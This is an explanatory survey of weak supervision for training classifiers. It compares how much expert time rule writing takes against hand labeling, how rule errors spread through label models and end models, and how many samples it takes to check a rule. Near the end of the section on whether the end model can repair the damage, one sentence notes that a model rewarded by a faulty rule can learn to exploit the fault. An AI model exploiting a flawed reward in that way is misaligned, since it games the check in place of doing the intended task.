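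Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them. On the restaurant reviews, they counted every unlabeled review as wrong. If they did the same on the larger task, someone labeling one text every 10 seconds would have finished 180 of the 10,000 texts in half an hour and scored at most 1.8%. Reaching 85% would take nearly 24 hours. A model trained on those 180 labels could have labeled the remaining texts and might have scored far higher. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can label a whole collection, but provides little evidence about which method trains the better model.

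Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 18 people that helps explain why rule writing slows down. Participants who had only the rule-writing part of the tool said it kept showing them examples their rules already covered. When active learning directed them to texts on which rules conflicted or the model was uncertain, their accuracy improved. Selecting which texts people read next seems to help rule writers as well as labelers.

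*HEPHA* (2025) tested whether editing rules adds anything to labeling images. Its software infers rules from a few labeled images, for example that a photograph showing tree roots depicts a mangrove forest. Sixteen people used it on tasks such as detecting glaucoma in pictures of eyes and telling apart four species of warbler. They could edit the rules in some sessions but only label more images in others. Each task had a 20-minute limit.

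On two everyday tasks, recognizing occupations and rooms, editing raised accuracy by about 10 points and took about the same time. On the eye and bird tasks, it raised accuracy by about 9 points but took five to six minutes longer. A few more minutes of labeling might have closed that gap. The participants knew little about glaucoma or warblers and had to work from a tutorial, so the result may not apply to an ophthalmologist. They could also see the accuracy for each class as they worked. Measuring that accuracy requires clean labels, which a real project would have to produce first.

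In *SciAnnotate* (2022), five non-experts marked up documents in almost half the time when they used rules, but they missed more cases, with recall falling by 11% compared with marking by hand.

### Specialists on their own task

No published experiment seems to have timed scarce experts, such as physicians or lawyers, on both writing rules and labeling data in their own field. The studies above relied mainly on students, crowd workers, programmers, and researchers working outside their specialties. Simulated experts can't provide this comparison, because a simulation has to assume how long each rule or label takes.

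*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* comes closest. One of its tasks, from a neuroscience company studying Parkinson's disease, was to decide whether a sentence shows that a kinase, a type of enzyme, acts on a particular protein. The annotators, who knew the field but had little programming experience, explained their labels in ordinary sentences. For example, a label was "true" because a form of the word "phosphorylate" appeared and fewer than eight words separated the names of the kinase and the protein. Software turned each explanation into several candidate rules, then discarded those that mislabeled the sentence being explained, gave every sentence the same label, or duplicated another rule. For this task, 30 explanations produced 122 candidates, and the software kept 20.

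On average, collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels. On the protein task, a model trained with 30 explanations had an F1 score of 47.3, compared with 42.1 for a model trained on 60 labels. Models trained on labels alone scored 46.8 with 150 examples and 51.0 with 300, so labeling would have caught up after roughly two and a half to five times as many hours. The specialists on this task may have worked at different speeds from the average, which would shift that estimate. Explanations had a much larger advantage on the spouse task, where only 8% of the pairs were true and the scores were 50.1 with explanations and 15.9 with labels.

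The comparison also leaves out the time needed to label the 1,011 protein sentences that both methods used to choose the end model's settings. At the paper's rate of two labels in the time of one explanation, labeling those sentences would take about 17 times as long as writing the 30 explanations. A project that already had them could train on 300, score about 51, and still have 711 left for choosing the settings.

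## How many hand labels does a set of rules replace?

Researchers can estimate how many clean labels would train a model as good as one trained with a finished set of rules, instead of timing people. They train one series of models on clean labels alone and another on clean labels plus the rules, adding more clean labels at each step. They then plot the scores as two learning curves, which meet at the crossover point.

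Zhang and colleagues' results on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to an online bank, illustrate how to read the curves. The model sorts each question into one of 77 types, and the task has 209 keyword rules.

| Clean labels | Accuracy, labels alone | Accuracy, labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| 125 | 37.8% | 66.7% |
| 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| 500 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
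| 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |

With about 60 clean labels, the rules add 33 percentage points. With 1,000 clean labels, they still add a little, though less than two points, so the crossover point is above 1,000.

A model trained with the rules and 250 labels was exactly as accurate as one trained on 500 labels alone, so for a project with 250 labels, the rules replaced another 250, not 1,000. Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 185 labels replaced at the top of the table and about 360 for a project that already has 500.

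The crossover point can be far from the number of labels the rules replace. If a set of rules were always worth 250 extra labels, the curves with and without rules would never cross, because 1,000 labels plus the rules would equal 1,250 labels, which are better than 1,000. The gap would shrink until random variation between training runs hid it. A high crossover point can therefore reflect a modest saving that fades slowly.

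### Early estimates from Google and Stanford

Some of the largest estimates come from Google. In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) adapted Snorkel to the company's systems and compared rules with hand-labeled training data on two of their three classification tasks: finding content about a certain topic, and finding content that mentions a certain category of products. For each of the two, one developer wrote eight or ten rules, which labeled 684,000 topic examples and 6.5 million product examples. Matching the resulting models took about 80,000 hand labels on the topic task and 12,000 on the product task.

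These numbers are high partly because the examples of interest were rare. They made up 0.86% of the test data for topics and 1.48% for products. If the hand-labeled training data had the same proportions, 80,000 labels would include only about 690 examples of the topic, and 12,000 would include about 180 of the products. The end model was also a logistic regression, a simple classifier that typically has to learn from its training labels what a pretrained language model has already learned about words.

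Much of the benefit came from tools that Google already had. One rule used an existing topic model to reject obviously unrelated content, and another used Google's database of facts to look up translations of keywords in ten languages. Bach and colleagues also removed every rule that relied on a resource too slow, expensive or private to use in the live product, which left only rules based on text patterns. The table gives each F1 score as a percentage of the score of a model trained directly on the hand-labeled development set.

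| Task | Pattern rules only | All rules |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 86 | 118 |
| Products | 63 | 105 |

The pattern rules, which are closest to what an expert could write from scratch, did worse than the development labels alone. The development sets were also large, with 11,000 labels for topics and 14,000 for products. On the product task, the developer had more hand labels while writing the rules than the 12,000 the rules are supposed to have replaced.

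Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues at Stanford made a similar comparison with clinicians in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (2020). The clinicians wrote rules for the text reports that accompany medical scans and recordings, and the researchers used the resulting labels to train networks that take only the scan or recording as input. Writing the rules took less than eight hours of clinician time per task, plus help from a computer scientist.

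The hours in the table below are the number of labels multiplied by a typical reading time, such as 1 minute 38 seconds for a chest X-ray. Dunnmon and colleagues took these reading times from the literature.

| Task | Rules | Hand labels | Hours to label by hand | Hand labels the rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, normal or abnormal | 20 | 50,000 | 1,360 | All 50,000 |
| Knee X-rays, normal or abnormal | 18 | 30,000 | 720 | More than 30,000 |
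| Head CT scans, bleeding or not | 7 | 4,000 | 440 | All 4,000 |
| Brain-wave recordings (EEG), seizure onset or not | 11 | 30,000 | 6,250 | 3,000 |

"Matched" here means the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak for head scans, because only 39 of the 340 scans available for tuning and testing showed bleeding. The main measure was AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, the rule-trained models scored 1.75 points below models trained on all the hand labels and 10.25 points above models trained on a tenth of them.

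The comparison of eight hours with hundreds or thousands is weaker than it looks, because the hours of hand labeling are hypothetical. Radiologists had recorded the chest X-ray labels during routine care. For the head scans, according to the 2019 preprint of *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, someone produced the training labels by reading the written reports, which presumably takes much less than the 6 minutes 38 seconds allowed for a scan. The 30,000 knee images came from about 3,000 exams, with one label per exam. If the reading time covers a whole exam, the estimate for that task drops from 720 hours to about 72.

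The EEG comparison has a different problem, because its "hand labels" were technicians' notes of possible seizures. *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) used what appears to be the same collection of 36,644 children's recordings, along with recordings from adults. A specialist checked a sample of the staff's annotations and found that only 37% of the marked seizures were real. The annotations also missed more than half of the real seizures. The rules therefore matched 3,000 labels of poor quality.

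Saab and colleagues treated these annotations as weak labels and trained networks on them directly, without expert-written rules. They estimated that having clinicians label all 136,014 recordings would take more than 25,000 hours and cost over $3 million. On one-minute clips, their networks reached AUCs of 93 for children and 94 for adults. The table compares these networks' F1 scores with those of the same type of network trained on a specialist's labels.

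| Patients | Specialist's labels | F1 | Staff annotations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 241 | 60 | 25,386 | 77 |
| Adults | 246 | 41 | 32,596 | 76 |

Tens of thousands of unreliable labels clearly beat about 240 clean ones from the specialist. Saab and colleagues did not try larger sets of the specialist's labels, so the number needed to match the unreliable labels could be anywhere above that.

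The large savings in the hospital studies, like those at Google, depended on earlier work. A physician had already examined each scan and written a report, so the rules only had to turn the report into a label. A lawyer reviewing new contracts has no such reports, so she shouldn't expect eight hours of rule writing to replace 50,000 labels.

### The case for ten labels per class

Zhu and colleagues argued that researchers had greatly overestimated the benefits of weak supervision. The methods they examined needed clean labels to choose their settings, and an expert who has those labels could train a model on them instead. For a fair comparison, both approaches should get the same clean labels.

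The comparison used eight English datasets and RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. One approach trained RoBERTa on the rules' labels with COSINE, one of the best methods available, and used the clean labels only to choose settings. The other trained it directly on the clean labels, without the rules.

With fewer than five clean labels per class, COSINE did better than direct training. With ten per class, direct training usually matched it, though tasks about relationships between two things in a sentence sometimes needed 20. For finding names in text, direct training needed at most 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and 400 on another. Those 400 were only 0.3% of the number of sentences the rules had labeled.

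Using clean labels only to choose settings wastes much of their value, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on the rules' labels and then continued training it on the clean ones. The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets.

| Task | Classes | 5 per class, labels alone → with rules | 50 per class, labels alone → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 77.0 → 84.1 | 88.0 → 88.2 |
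| Film reviews | 2 | 70.5 → 79.7 | 88.0 → 86.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 74.0 → 84.0 | 95.0 → 91.0 |
| Types of question | 6 | 63.0 → 84.0 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 10 | 42.0 → 59.0 | 72.0 → 73.0 |

With five labels per class, the rules added between 7 and 21 points. With 50 per class, they added at most one point and lowered accuracy on both kinds of review. For the Yelp reviews, 50 per class is 100 labels, which would take less than two hours at a minute each.

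Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean labels that agreed with the rules' labels for the same examples. The combination worked best when around half agreed, and accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% did. A clean label that disagrees with the rules shows where they are wrong, but one that agrees may only reinforce what the model has already learned from them, including their mistakes.

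An expert can't easily take advantage of this, because she doesn't know which examples contradict her rules until she has labeled them. If the rules are right 80% of the time, she would have to label about 250 random examples to find 50 that contradict her rules. She would probably find them faster by starting with examples where the rules conflict with each other.

Zhu and colleagues, like Ngai and Yarowsky, expected rule writing to be more expensive than labeling because it requires programming skills, but they did not measure how long either job takes.

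### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhang and colleagues reproduced these results and agreed that many existing datasets have low crossover points. Four of the six they checked were below 200 labels. They attributed this to the datasets, most of which have only a few classes, similar in size, and require little specialist knowledge. In their own benchmark, the crossover points were above 1,000 labels for the bank questions and for Amazon31, a set of product reviews in 31 categories.

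The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. The number of classes explains part of the difference, since a model usually needs a few examples of each class. With 77 types of bank question, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the ten at which training directly on labels usually caught up in the earlier study. The two teams also set up the comparison differently. In the earlier study, ten labels per class were enough to beat a rule-trained model that used clean labels only for choosing settings, while Zhang and colleagues let the rule-trained model continue training on them.

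Uneven classes also raise the crossover point, because a random sample contains few examples of the rare classes, while rules can target them directly. The clearest case is the terms-of-service dataset, Claude9 (unrelated to the AI model Claude). More than 90% of its sentences contain no unfair term, so a random sample of 200 would include fewer than 20 unfair ones, with two or three for each of the eight types.

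Zhang and colleagues scored this task by macro-averaged F1, which gives each of the nine classes equal weight however rare it is.

| Clean labels | F1, labels alone | F1, labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 48.3 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

There was no crossover at 200 labels, the largest number tested. The paper's text gives the remaining gap as 5%, but these figures show a gap of 23.5 points. The two models had almost the same plain accuracy, 91.3% and 91.4%, because a model can score above 90% by calling every sentence fair. How valuable the rules seem here depends on how much the rare classes matter, and those are the classes a lawyer looking for unfair terms wants to find.

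Better rules raise the crossover point too. Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set of rules for ChemProt, the task about chemicals and proteins, after consulting a neuroscience PhD student. They added spaces around keywords so that a rule for "not" would no longer match "notable", dropped a rule for the word "induce", which was too general, and made some rules check how far a keyword was from the names of the chemical and the protein. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63%.

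With the revised rules, the crossover point on F1 doubled from about 800 labels to 1,600, but the improvement was smaller than that suggests. With 803 clean labels, the model was 77.8% accurate with the revised rules and 77.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the curves are this close, a slight change in either can move the crossover point by hundreds of labels.

The number of labels replaced is more stable. The next table gives this number for all five tasks, calculated as it was for the bank questions, with linear interpolation between the measured points.

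| Task | Clean labels used with the rules | Labels alone needed for the same score | Labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Product reviews | 363 | 590 | 230 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Voice requests, 18 types | 254 | 435 | 180 |
| Terms of service | 50 | 200 | 150 |

The estimates are rough, especially for the terms of service, where scores varied widely between runs. Still, all five sets of rules replaced between 150 and 250 labels at these points, far fewer than a crossover point above 1,000 might suggest. The crossover points don't count the labeled examples available to the people who wrote or revised the rules, which numbered about 250 for four of the tasks and 24 for the terms of service.

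Zhang and colleagues counted labels rather than hours and wrote the new rules themselves, so the benchmark doesn't measure how long an outside expert would take to write them. Even at a minute each, the 209 rules for the bank questions would take about three and a half hours, while labeling 250 short questions at 30 seconds each would take about two hours. Rules are more likely to be worth writing when each label is slow to produce or the important examples are hard to find.

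### Stronger models and better-chosen labels

The end model also affects the crossover point. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on one million, ten million and 100 billion words. With little pretraining, the model quickly learned the rules' mistakes and struggled to outperform the rules. With extensive pretraining, its early predictions were more accurate than the rules' labels, even though it had trained only on those labels. It started copying the rules' mistakes later, so stopping training before then produced a much better model.

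Pretraining therefore makes rules more useful, but it also makes small numbers of clean labels more useful. Zhu and colleagues cite a method that reached 85.9% accuracy on news topics with four labeled examples in total. COSINE needed 20 clean labels in addition to the rules to reach 84.2%. Zhu and colleagues expect rules to help more in languages that lack a strong pretrained model. The translation experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since its crossover point was highest for Norwegian.

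Which examples the expert labels can also matter. Zhang and colleagues used random samples of clean labels, but an expert could choose examples through active learning. Google Research (2025) published a method for training ad-safety classifiers this way. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), reports that 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. A language model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55% to 65% more closely after training on the smaller set.

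That cuts the number of labels by a factor of between 220 and 400. The "10,000x" in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems. Since the comparison was between expert labels and crowd labels, some of the gain may come from more accurate labels rather than better-chosen examples. The comparison did not involve rules, but it suggests that rules could replace fewer labels than the early estimates implied, because if an expert can train a good classifier with 400 labels, rules can save her at most 400.

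Selecting which examples to label doesn't always help much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok and compared four selection strategies with random sampling. When a version of the language model Qwen supplied the labels, the best strategy scored at most about two points higher than random sampling, and two of the four scored lower throughout.

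No published study seems to have measured a crossover point for expert-written rules with a current large language model as the end model. BoxWRENCH used RoBERTa and models similar to BERT, which are small by 2026 standards. A larger model would probably need fewer clean labels to learn a task, but it might also learn more from the same rules, so the crossover point could move in either direction.

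## What happens when a rule is wrong?

A labeler who misreads a clinical note produces one wrong label. A mistake in a rule produces a wrong label on every note that the mistake affects. The expected number is

wrong labels = examples × coverage × (1 − precision).

If a rule covers 20% of a million examples with 90% precision, it produces 200,000 labels, of which 20,000 are wrong. With the same coverage and precision on ten million examples, it would produce 200,000 wrong labels.

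The harm depends on both the number and the pattern of the mistakes. Suppose the expert who wrote the cardiomegaly rule forgot about negation. The rule then also labels documents that say "no evidence of an enlarged heart" as cases of cardiomegaly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that errors like this are not random. The rule gives a document the same wrong label every time it runs.

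### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose a labeler gets one note in ten wrong at random. Out of 100 notes that deny an enlarged heart, she correctly labels about 90 "no". A model that can't tell the mistakes from the rest does best by predicting "no" for all 100, and more notes make that majority clearer. The rule labels all 100 notes "yes", so more notes only reinforce the error.

The table below compares random labeling mistakes with a rule's mistakes, assuming that 2% of all labels are wrong in both cases. The rule's mistakes are all on negated notes, and the end model learns to repeat them. Limited data alone is assumed to add 4 percentage points of error when the model is trained on 10,000 notes, an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of notes.

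| Notes | Wrong labels | Model's error, random slips | Model's error, negated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The error approaches zero with random slips, even though the number of wrong labels keeps growing, but it never falls below 2% with the negation mistake.

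In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to 70% of a set of English news articles. BERT, a pretrained language model, lost only about 10 points of accuracy. The articles covered four topics, so the right label was still the most common one within each topic. It stayed on 30% of the articles, while each of the three wrong labels went to about 23%.

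Another test applied rules to news in Hausa, a major African language. One rule, for the topic "Africa", used a list of African countries and their capitals. The rules were wrong about half the time, and models trained on their labels were up to 35 points less accurate than models trained on clean labels. This result isn't directly comparable with the English one, because the Hausa training set had about 2,000 texts and the English set had 108,000.

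When the errors were random, the training penalty was clearly higher on examples with wrong labels than on those with correct ones, so a program could pick out most of the wrong labels. When the errors came from the rules, the penalties overlapped much more because BERT learned the wrong labels about as fast as the correct ones.

### When rules agree

An expert might expect her other rules to outvote a faulty one. That works only if the other rules make different mistakes.

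Suppose three rules are copies of one rule that is right 70% of the time. Each vote has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, of being right. A label model that treats the rules as independent multiplies the three odds, which gives 12.7 to 1, or a confidence of 93%. With five copies, the confidence would be 98.6%. But the copies add no evidence, so the label still has only a 70% chance of being right.

Copies can also outvote a more accurate rule. If an independent rule with 90% accuracy votes "no" and the three copies vote "yes", the label model gives "yes" a 59% chance. If it counted the copies as one rule, it would give "no" a 79% chance.

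Estimating the rules' accuracies from their votes makes the problem worse. In the method by Fu and colleagues, the share of examples on which two rules agree, minus the share on which they disagree, should equal (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the rules' accuracies. For example, two independent rules with 70% accuracy agree on 58% of examples and disagree on 42%, a difference of 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4. Two copies of the same rule always agree, so the equation becomes (2a − 1)² = 1, and the method estimates each copy's accuracy as 100%.

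Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, derived a limit on how far such misjudgments can shift a label's probability. They compared a label model that assumes independence with one that includes dependencies between rules:

gap in probability ≤ ½ × (total difference in the rules' weights) + ¼ × (total strength of the added dependencies).

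A rule's weight is half the natural logarithm of its vote's strength, or 0.42 for a rule with 70% accuracy. A correct model would give each of the three copies a third of that weight. The weights therefore differ from the correct ones by 0.85 in total, and the bound on the gap is 42 percentage points. The actual gap is 23 points, between 93% and 70%.

A second result gives an upper bound on the end model's error. One term, which covers how well training fits the available data, normally shrinks as data is added. The other terms depend only on the misjudged weights and dependencies, so more data doesn't reduce them. The actual error may be lower than the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that more documents will fix the problem.

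Adding dependencies between rules to the label model, the obvious remedy, worked badly in experiments. Rühling Cachay and colleagues wrote 135 rules for film reviews, each searching for a word or a pair of words. Some rules were meant to correct others. For example, the rule for "not worth" votes negative on reviews where the rule for "worth" votes positive. They also wrote 85 rules to tell professors' biographies from teachers'. They found the strongest dependencies using the true labels, which a real project couldn't do, and added them to the label model.

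Adding the few strongest dependencies between rules to the label model raised AUC on the film reviews by less than half a point. Adding more made the end model up to 8 points worse than ignoring dependencies altogether, probably because the rules were already close to independent and a more complex label model needs more data.

Other methods, such as the one proposed in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), infer the dependencies from the votes alone. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind, it also lowered performance. Their results suggest that mild dependence is often safe to ignore, but their rules searched for different words, so this may not hold for rules that are near copies. An expert who notices that three of her rules search for almost the same phrase can merge them.

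### Can the end model repair the damage?

An end model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they call the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a GPT-4-level student learned from the labels of a GPT-2-level teacher and closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

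A model trained on a rule's labels can avoid learning some of the rule's mistakes. Lang and colleagues worked out when this can happen. The wrongly labeled examples must have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the model must usually give neighbors the same answer. Learning a wrong label would then make the model get many of those neighbors wrong, which would raise its training loss.

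In the cardiomegaly example, "no evidence of an enlarged heart" means much the same as "heart size is normal". If another rule correctly labels notes containing the second phrase "no", a model that recognizes the similarity may correct the wrong labels on notes containing the first. If no rule covers notes containing the second phrase, the model has no basis for correcting those labels.

For each class, Lang and colleagues proved a bound on the student's error on the examples that the rules label:

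student's error ≤ (disagreement with the rules' labels) + α(1 − 1.5c).

This leaves out a term for examples on which the student gives inconsistent answers to paraphrases. Here α is the share of the class that the rules label wrongly, which must be below one half. The number c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. It is zero if the two groups have no neighbors in common and close to 1 if any large group of correctly labeled examples has neighbors throughout a similar share of the wrongly labeled ones. When c is above two-thirds, the last term is negative, so the student must be closer to the truth than to the rules.

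The theory was tested on film reviews with a very crude rule. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. Otherwise it abstained. The student was a simple classifier that used sentence representations from a pretrained model. The errors below are the worst from five training runs.

| Reviews | c | Rule's error | Student's error, same reviews | Student's error where the rule abstains |
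|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the theory predicted. The theory's formula limits the student's error on negative reviews to 9%, below the rule's 11%. On positive reviews the limit is 37%, above the rule's 33%, so the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule didn't cover.

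The choice of student model also matters. A classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule, and would have no basis for a prediction when the rule's two words were both missing.

Later theory has found other things that can keep a student from copying its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: a more capable student, stronger limits on how closely it may fit the labels, and stopping training early. It adds that having few examples can help, because the student may then lack the information to reproduce its teacher exactly. In the linear models it studies, a student with enough examples could recover the teacher exactly, so more rule-labeled data could make it copy the rule more closely.

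*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) connects the student's expected improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. A student that agrees with every label the rules produce can't do better than the rules.

Random and systematic errors also have different effects in mathematical models. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out much of the teacher's random variation, but its performance is limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to represent. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found a more optimistic result for one simple kind of network. The student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. But they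 identified conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

Results with expert-style rules vary just as widely. In *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of the rules' combined labels with that of a pretrained model trained on those labels.

| Task | Rules' labels | End model | Same model, clean labels |
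|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, English | 63.8 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews | 71.0 | 83.4 | 93.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 70.2 | 87.7 | 96.9 |
| Types of question | 60.8 | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| News topics, Yorùbá | 58.1 | 64.1 | 77.2 |
| News topics, Hausa | 47.9 | 46.1 | 81.6 |

The end model closed about three-quarters of the gap between the rules and clean labels on English news topics, a sixth on question types, and none on Hausa. Some of the gains probably come from examples where every rule abstained and a majority vote is only a guess, so the model may have corrected fewer wrong labels than the table suggests.

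On the harder tasks, the most damaging errors came when the end model repeated a rule's wrong label, often with high confidence. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model has avoided the rule's mistake. COSINE, the method from the earlier comparison with clean labels, retrains a model on its own most confident predictions, and it raised accuracy on Hausa by only about 3.5 points.

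Zhu and colleagues' own method did better, raising accuracy to 94.8% on question types and 59.1% on Hausa. It keeps adjusting the training labels so that a model trained on them improves on a set of clean examples. It needs clean labels, though, and Zhu and colleagues found in *Weaker Than You Think* that 300 of them were enough for 93% accuracy on question types without any rules.

Evidence on stopping training early is mixed. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found that, in a theoretical model with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but may lose the benefit if training continues. *Weaker Than You Think* reported the same pattern for well-pretrained models. But Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) found no such early phase in *NoiseBench*, a set of tests on finding names in news text, where models began fitting real labeling mistakes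 immediately. For labels from a mixture of rules, name lists and other models, using the test set to choose the best stopping point raised the F1 score only from 65.9 to 67.0.

These findings may not carry over to much stronger models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, and so could imitate human errors more easily than the models it tested. A model rewarded according to a faulty rule, rather than trained on labels from it, can also learn to exploit the fault.

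### Errors concentrated in one group

A rule can be accurate on average and still fail completely for some people. Suppose all 20,000 wrong labels come from one hospital, whose reports include the checklist line "Enlarged heart: no". The rule's overall precision is still 90%, but it is wrong about every patient there with a normal heart.

The end model is also unlikely to correct these labels. If every report from the hospital has the same line, its healthy patients resemble few correctly labeled cases. The model might even learn to treat the hospital's report format as a sign of disease.

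In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a related problem. They trained teacher models on labeled data in which a minority group was often scarce. Each teacher then labeled a second dataset, in which the minority's share could be different, to train a stronger student. In one test, the models identified types of bird, and the minority was birds photographed against an unusual background.

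In their theory, the student always improves on its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both datasets and the student's dataset is large enough. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than its teacher even with unlimited data. In the simplest case, the student's extra error from the imbalance is proportional to the squared difference between the shares. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's, and 50% of the test data. The student's extra error is then proportional to (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, and the teacher's to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. If the groups differ enough, the student's larger error from the imbalance outweighs its other gains.

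Tests with five pretrained image models on four datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its improvement over the teacher. This held for average accuracy and for accuracy on the worst-performing group.

An expert writing rules can face much the same problem as these teachers, which were trained models. If she writes her rules from a development set with few children, applying them to a collection with many children won't make up for what she didn't see.

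Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy in retraining the student on the examples about which it was most confident, with a training penalty that is more forgiving of wrong labels. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21% on the bird photographs and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. But it may work less well when a rule's mistakes are easy to learn, since end models were often confidently wrong on the harder language tasks.

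### Labelers' errors and the advantage of editing

Labelers make systematic errors too. If the guidelines omit a borderline case or are unclear about it, everyone who follows them may make the same mistake. Labelers can also share a bias that the guidelines don't cover.

*NoiseBench* found that experts' labeling mistakes lowered a model's score much more than random errors did. Merdjanovska and colleagues used a well-known collection of news articles in which experts had labeled the names of people, places and organizations. A later project had corrected about 7% of the labels. A model trained on the corrected labels had an F1 score of 94.0, and one trained on the original expert labels scored 89.8. The team then created random errors at a similar rate, with the same kinds of confusion between categories, and a model trained on those labels scored 93.7.

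The result was reversed for labels from the mixture of rules and other automatic sources. About 40% of those labels were wrong, and the model trained on them scored 65.9, compared with 63.1 for simulated errors at a similar rate. Errors made by rules are therefore not always worse than random ones, at least when the random errors match how often the rules confuse each pair of categories.

Rules and labelers thus differ in degree, but a systematic error is easier to correct when it comes from a rule. The table of votes shows which rule labeled each example, so an expert who finds one wrong label can trace it to the faulty rule and find every other label that rule gave. She can then make the cardiomegaly rule abstain when "no" appears within five words before "enlarged heart", and run it again on all million notes. If the wrong labels all come from phrases like "no evidence of an enlarged heart",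 this one edit removes all 20,000. Correcting hand labels, as in the chest-tightness example, would mean rereading notes.

An edit can miss some errors and cause others. This one would not catch "Enlarged heart: no", because the negation comes after the condition. It would also make the rule abstain on "no change in the enlarged heart", losing a correct label, since the patient does have the condition. If the edit made the rule vote "no" instead of abstaining, it would add a wrong label. The expert also has to retrain the end model, because editing the rule doesn't change what the model has already learned.

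Removing wrong labels can improve a model far more than using training methods designed to resist them. In *NoiseBench*, the best of six such methods raised the F1 score from 65.9 to 69.5 on labels from a mixture of rules and other sources. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 81.1, despite the smaller training set. But identifying those sentences required the corrected labels.

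An expert can fix a rule only after someone notices that it is wrong. Other rules may agree with it because they share the mistake, and the end model may have learned the mistake even if it is confident. Someone usually has to read a sample of the rule's labels to find the problem. Until then, the rule keeps making the same mistake on new data, and another 100,000 notes would add about 2,000 wrong labels.

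## How much expert time does checking the rules take?

To check a rule, an expert takes a random sample of the examples it labeled, labels them herself without looking at the rule's labels, and counts the disagreements. How long this takes depends mainly on how low an error rate she wants to confirm.

### How many examples to check

If a rule mislabels a share p of examples, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rule with a 5% error rate would make no mistakes in 59 labels only 4.8% of the time, so an expert who checks 59 labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the rule's error rate is below 5%.

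*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on planning small medical trials, uses the same reasoning for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. If α is the accepted chance of being misled, the upper limit on the error rate is

1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, the limit is close to 3/n for all but very small samples.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all correct | Time at a minute each |
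|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 14 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

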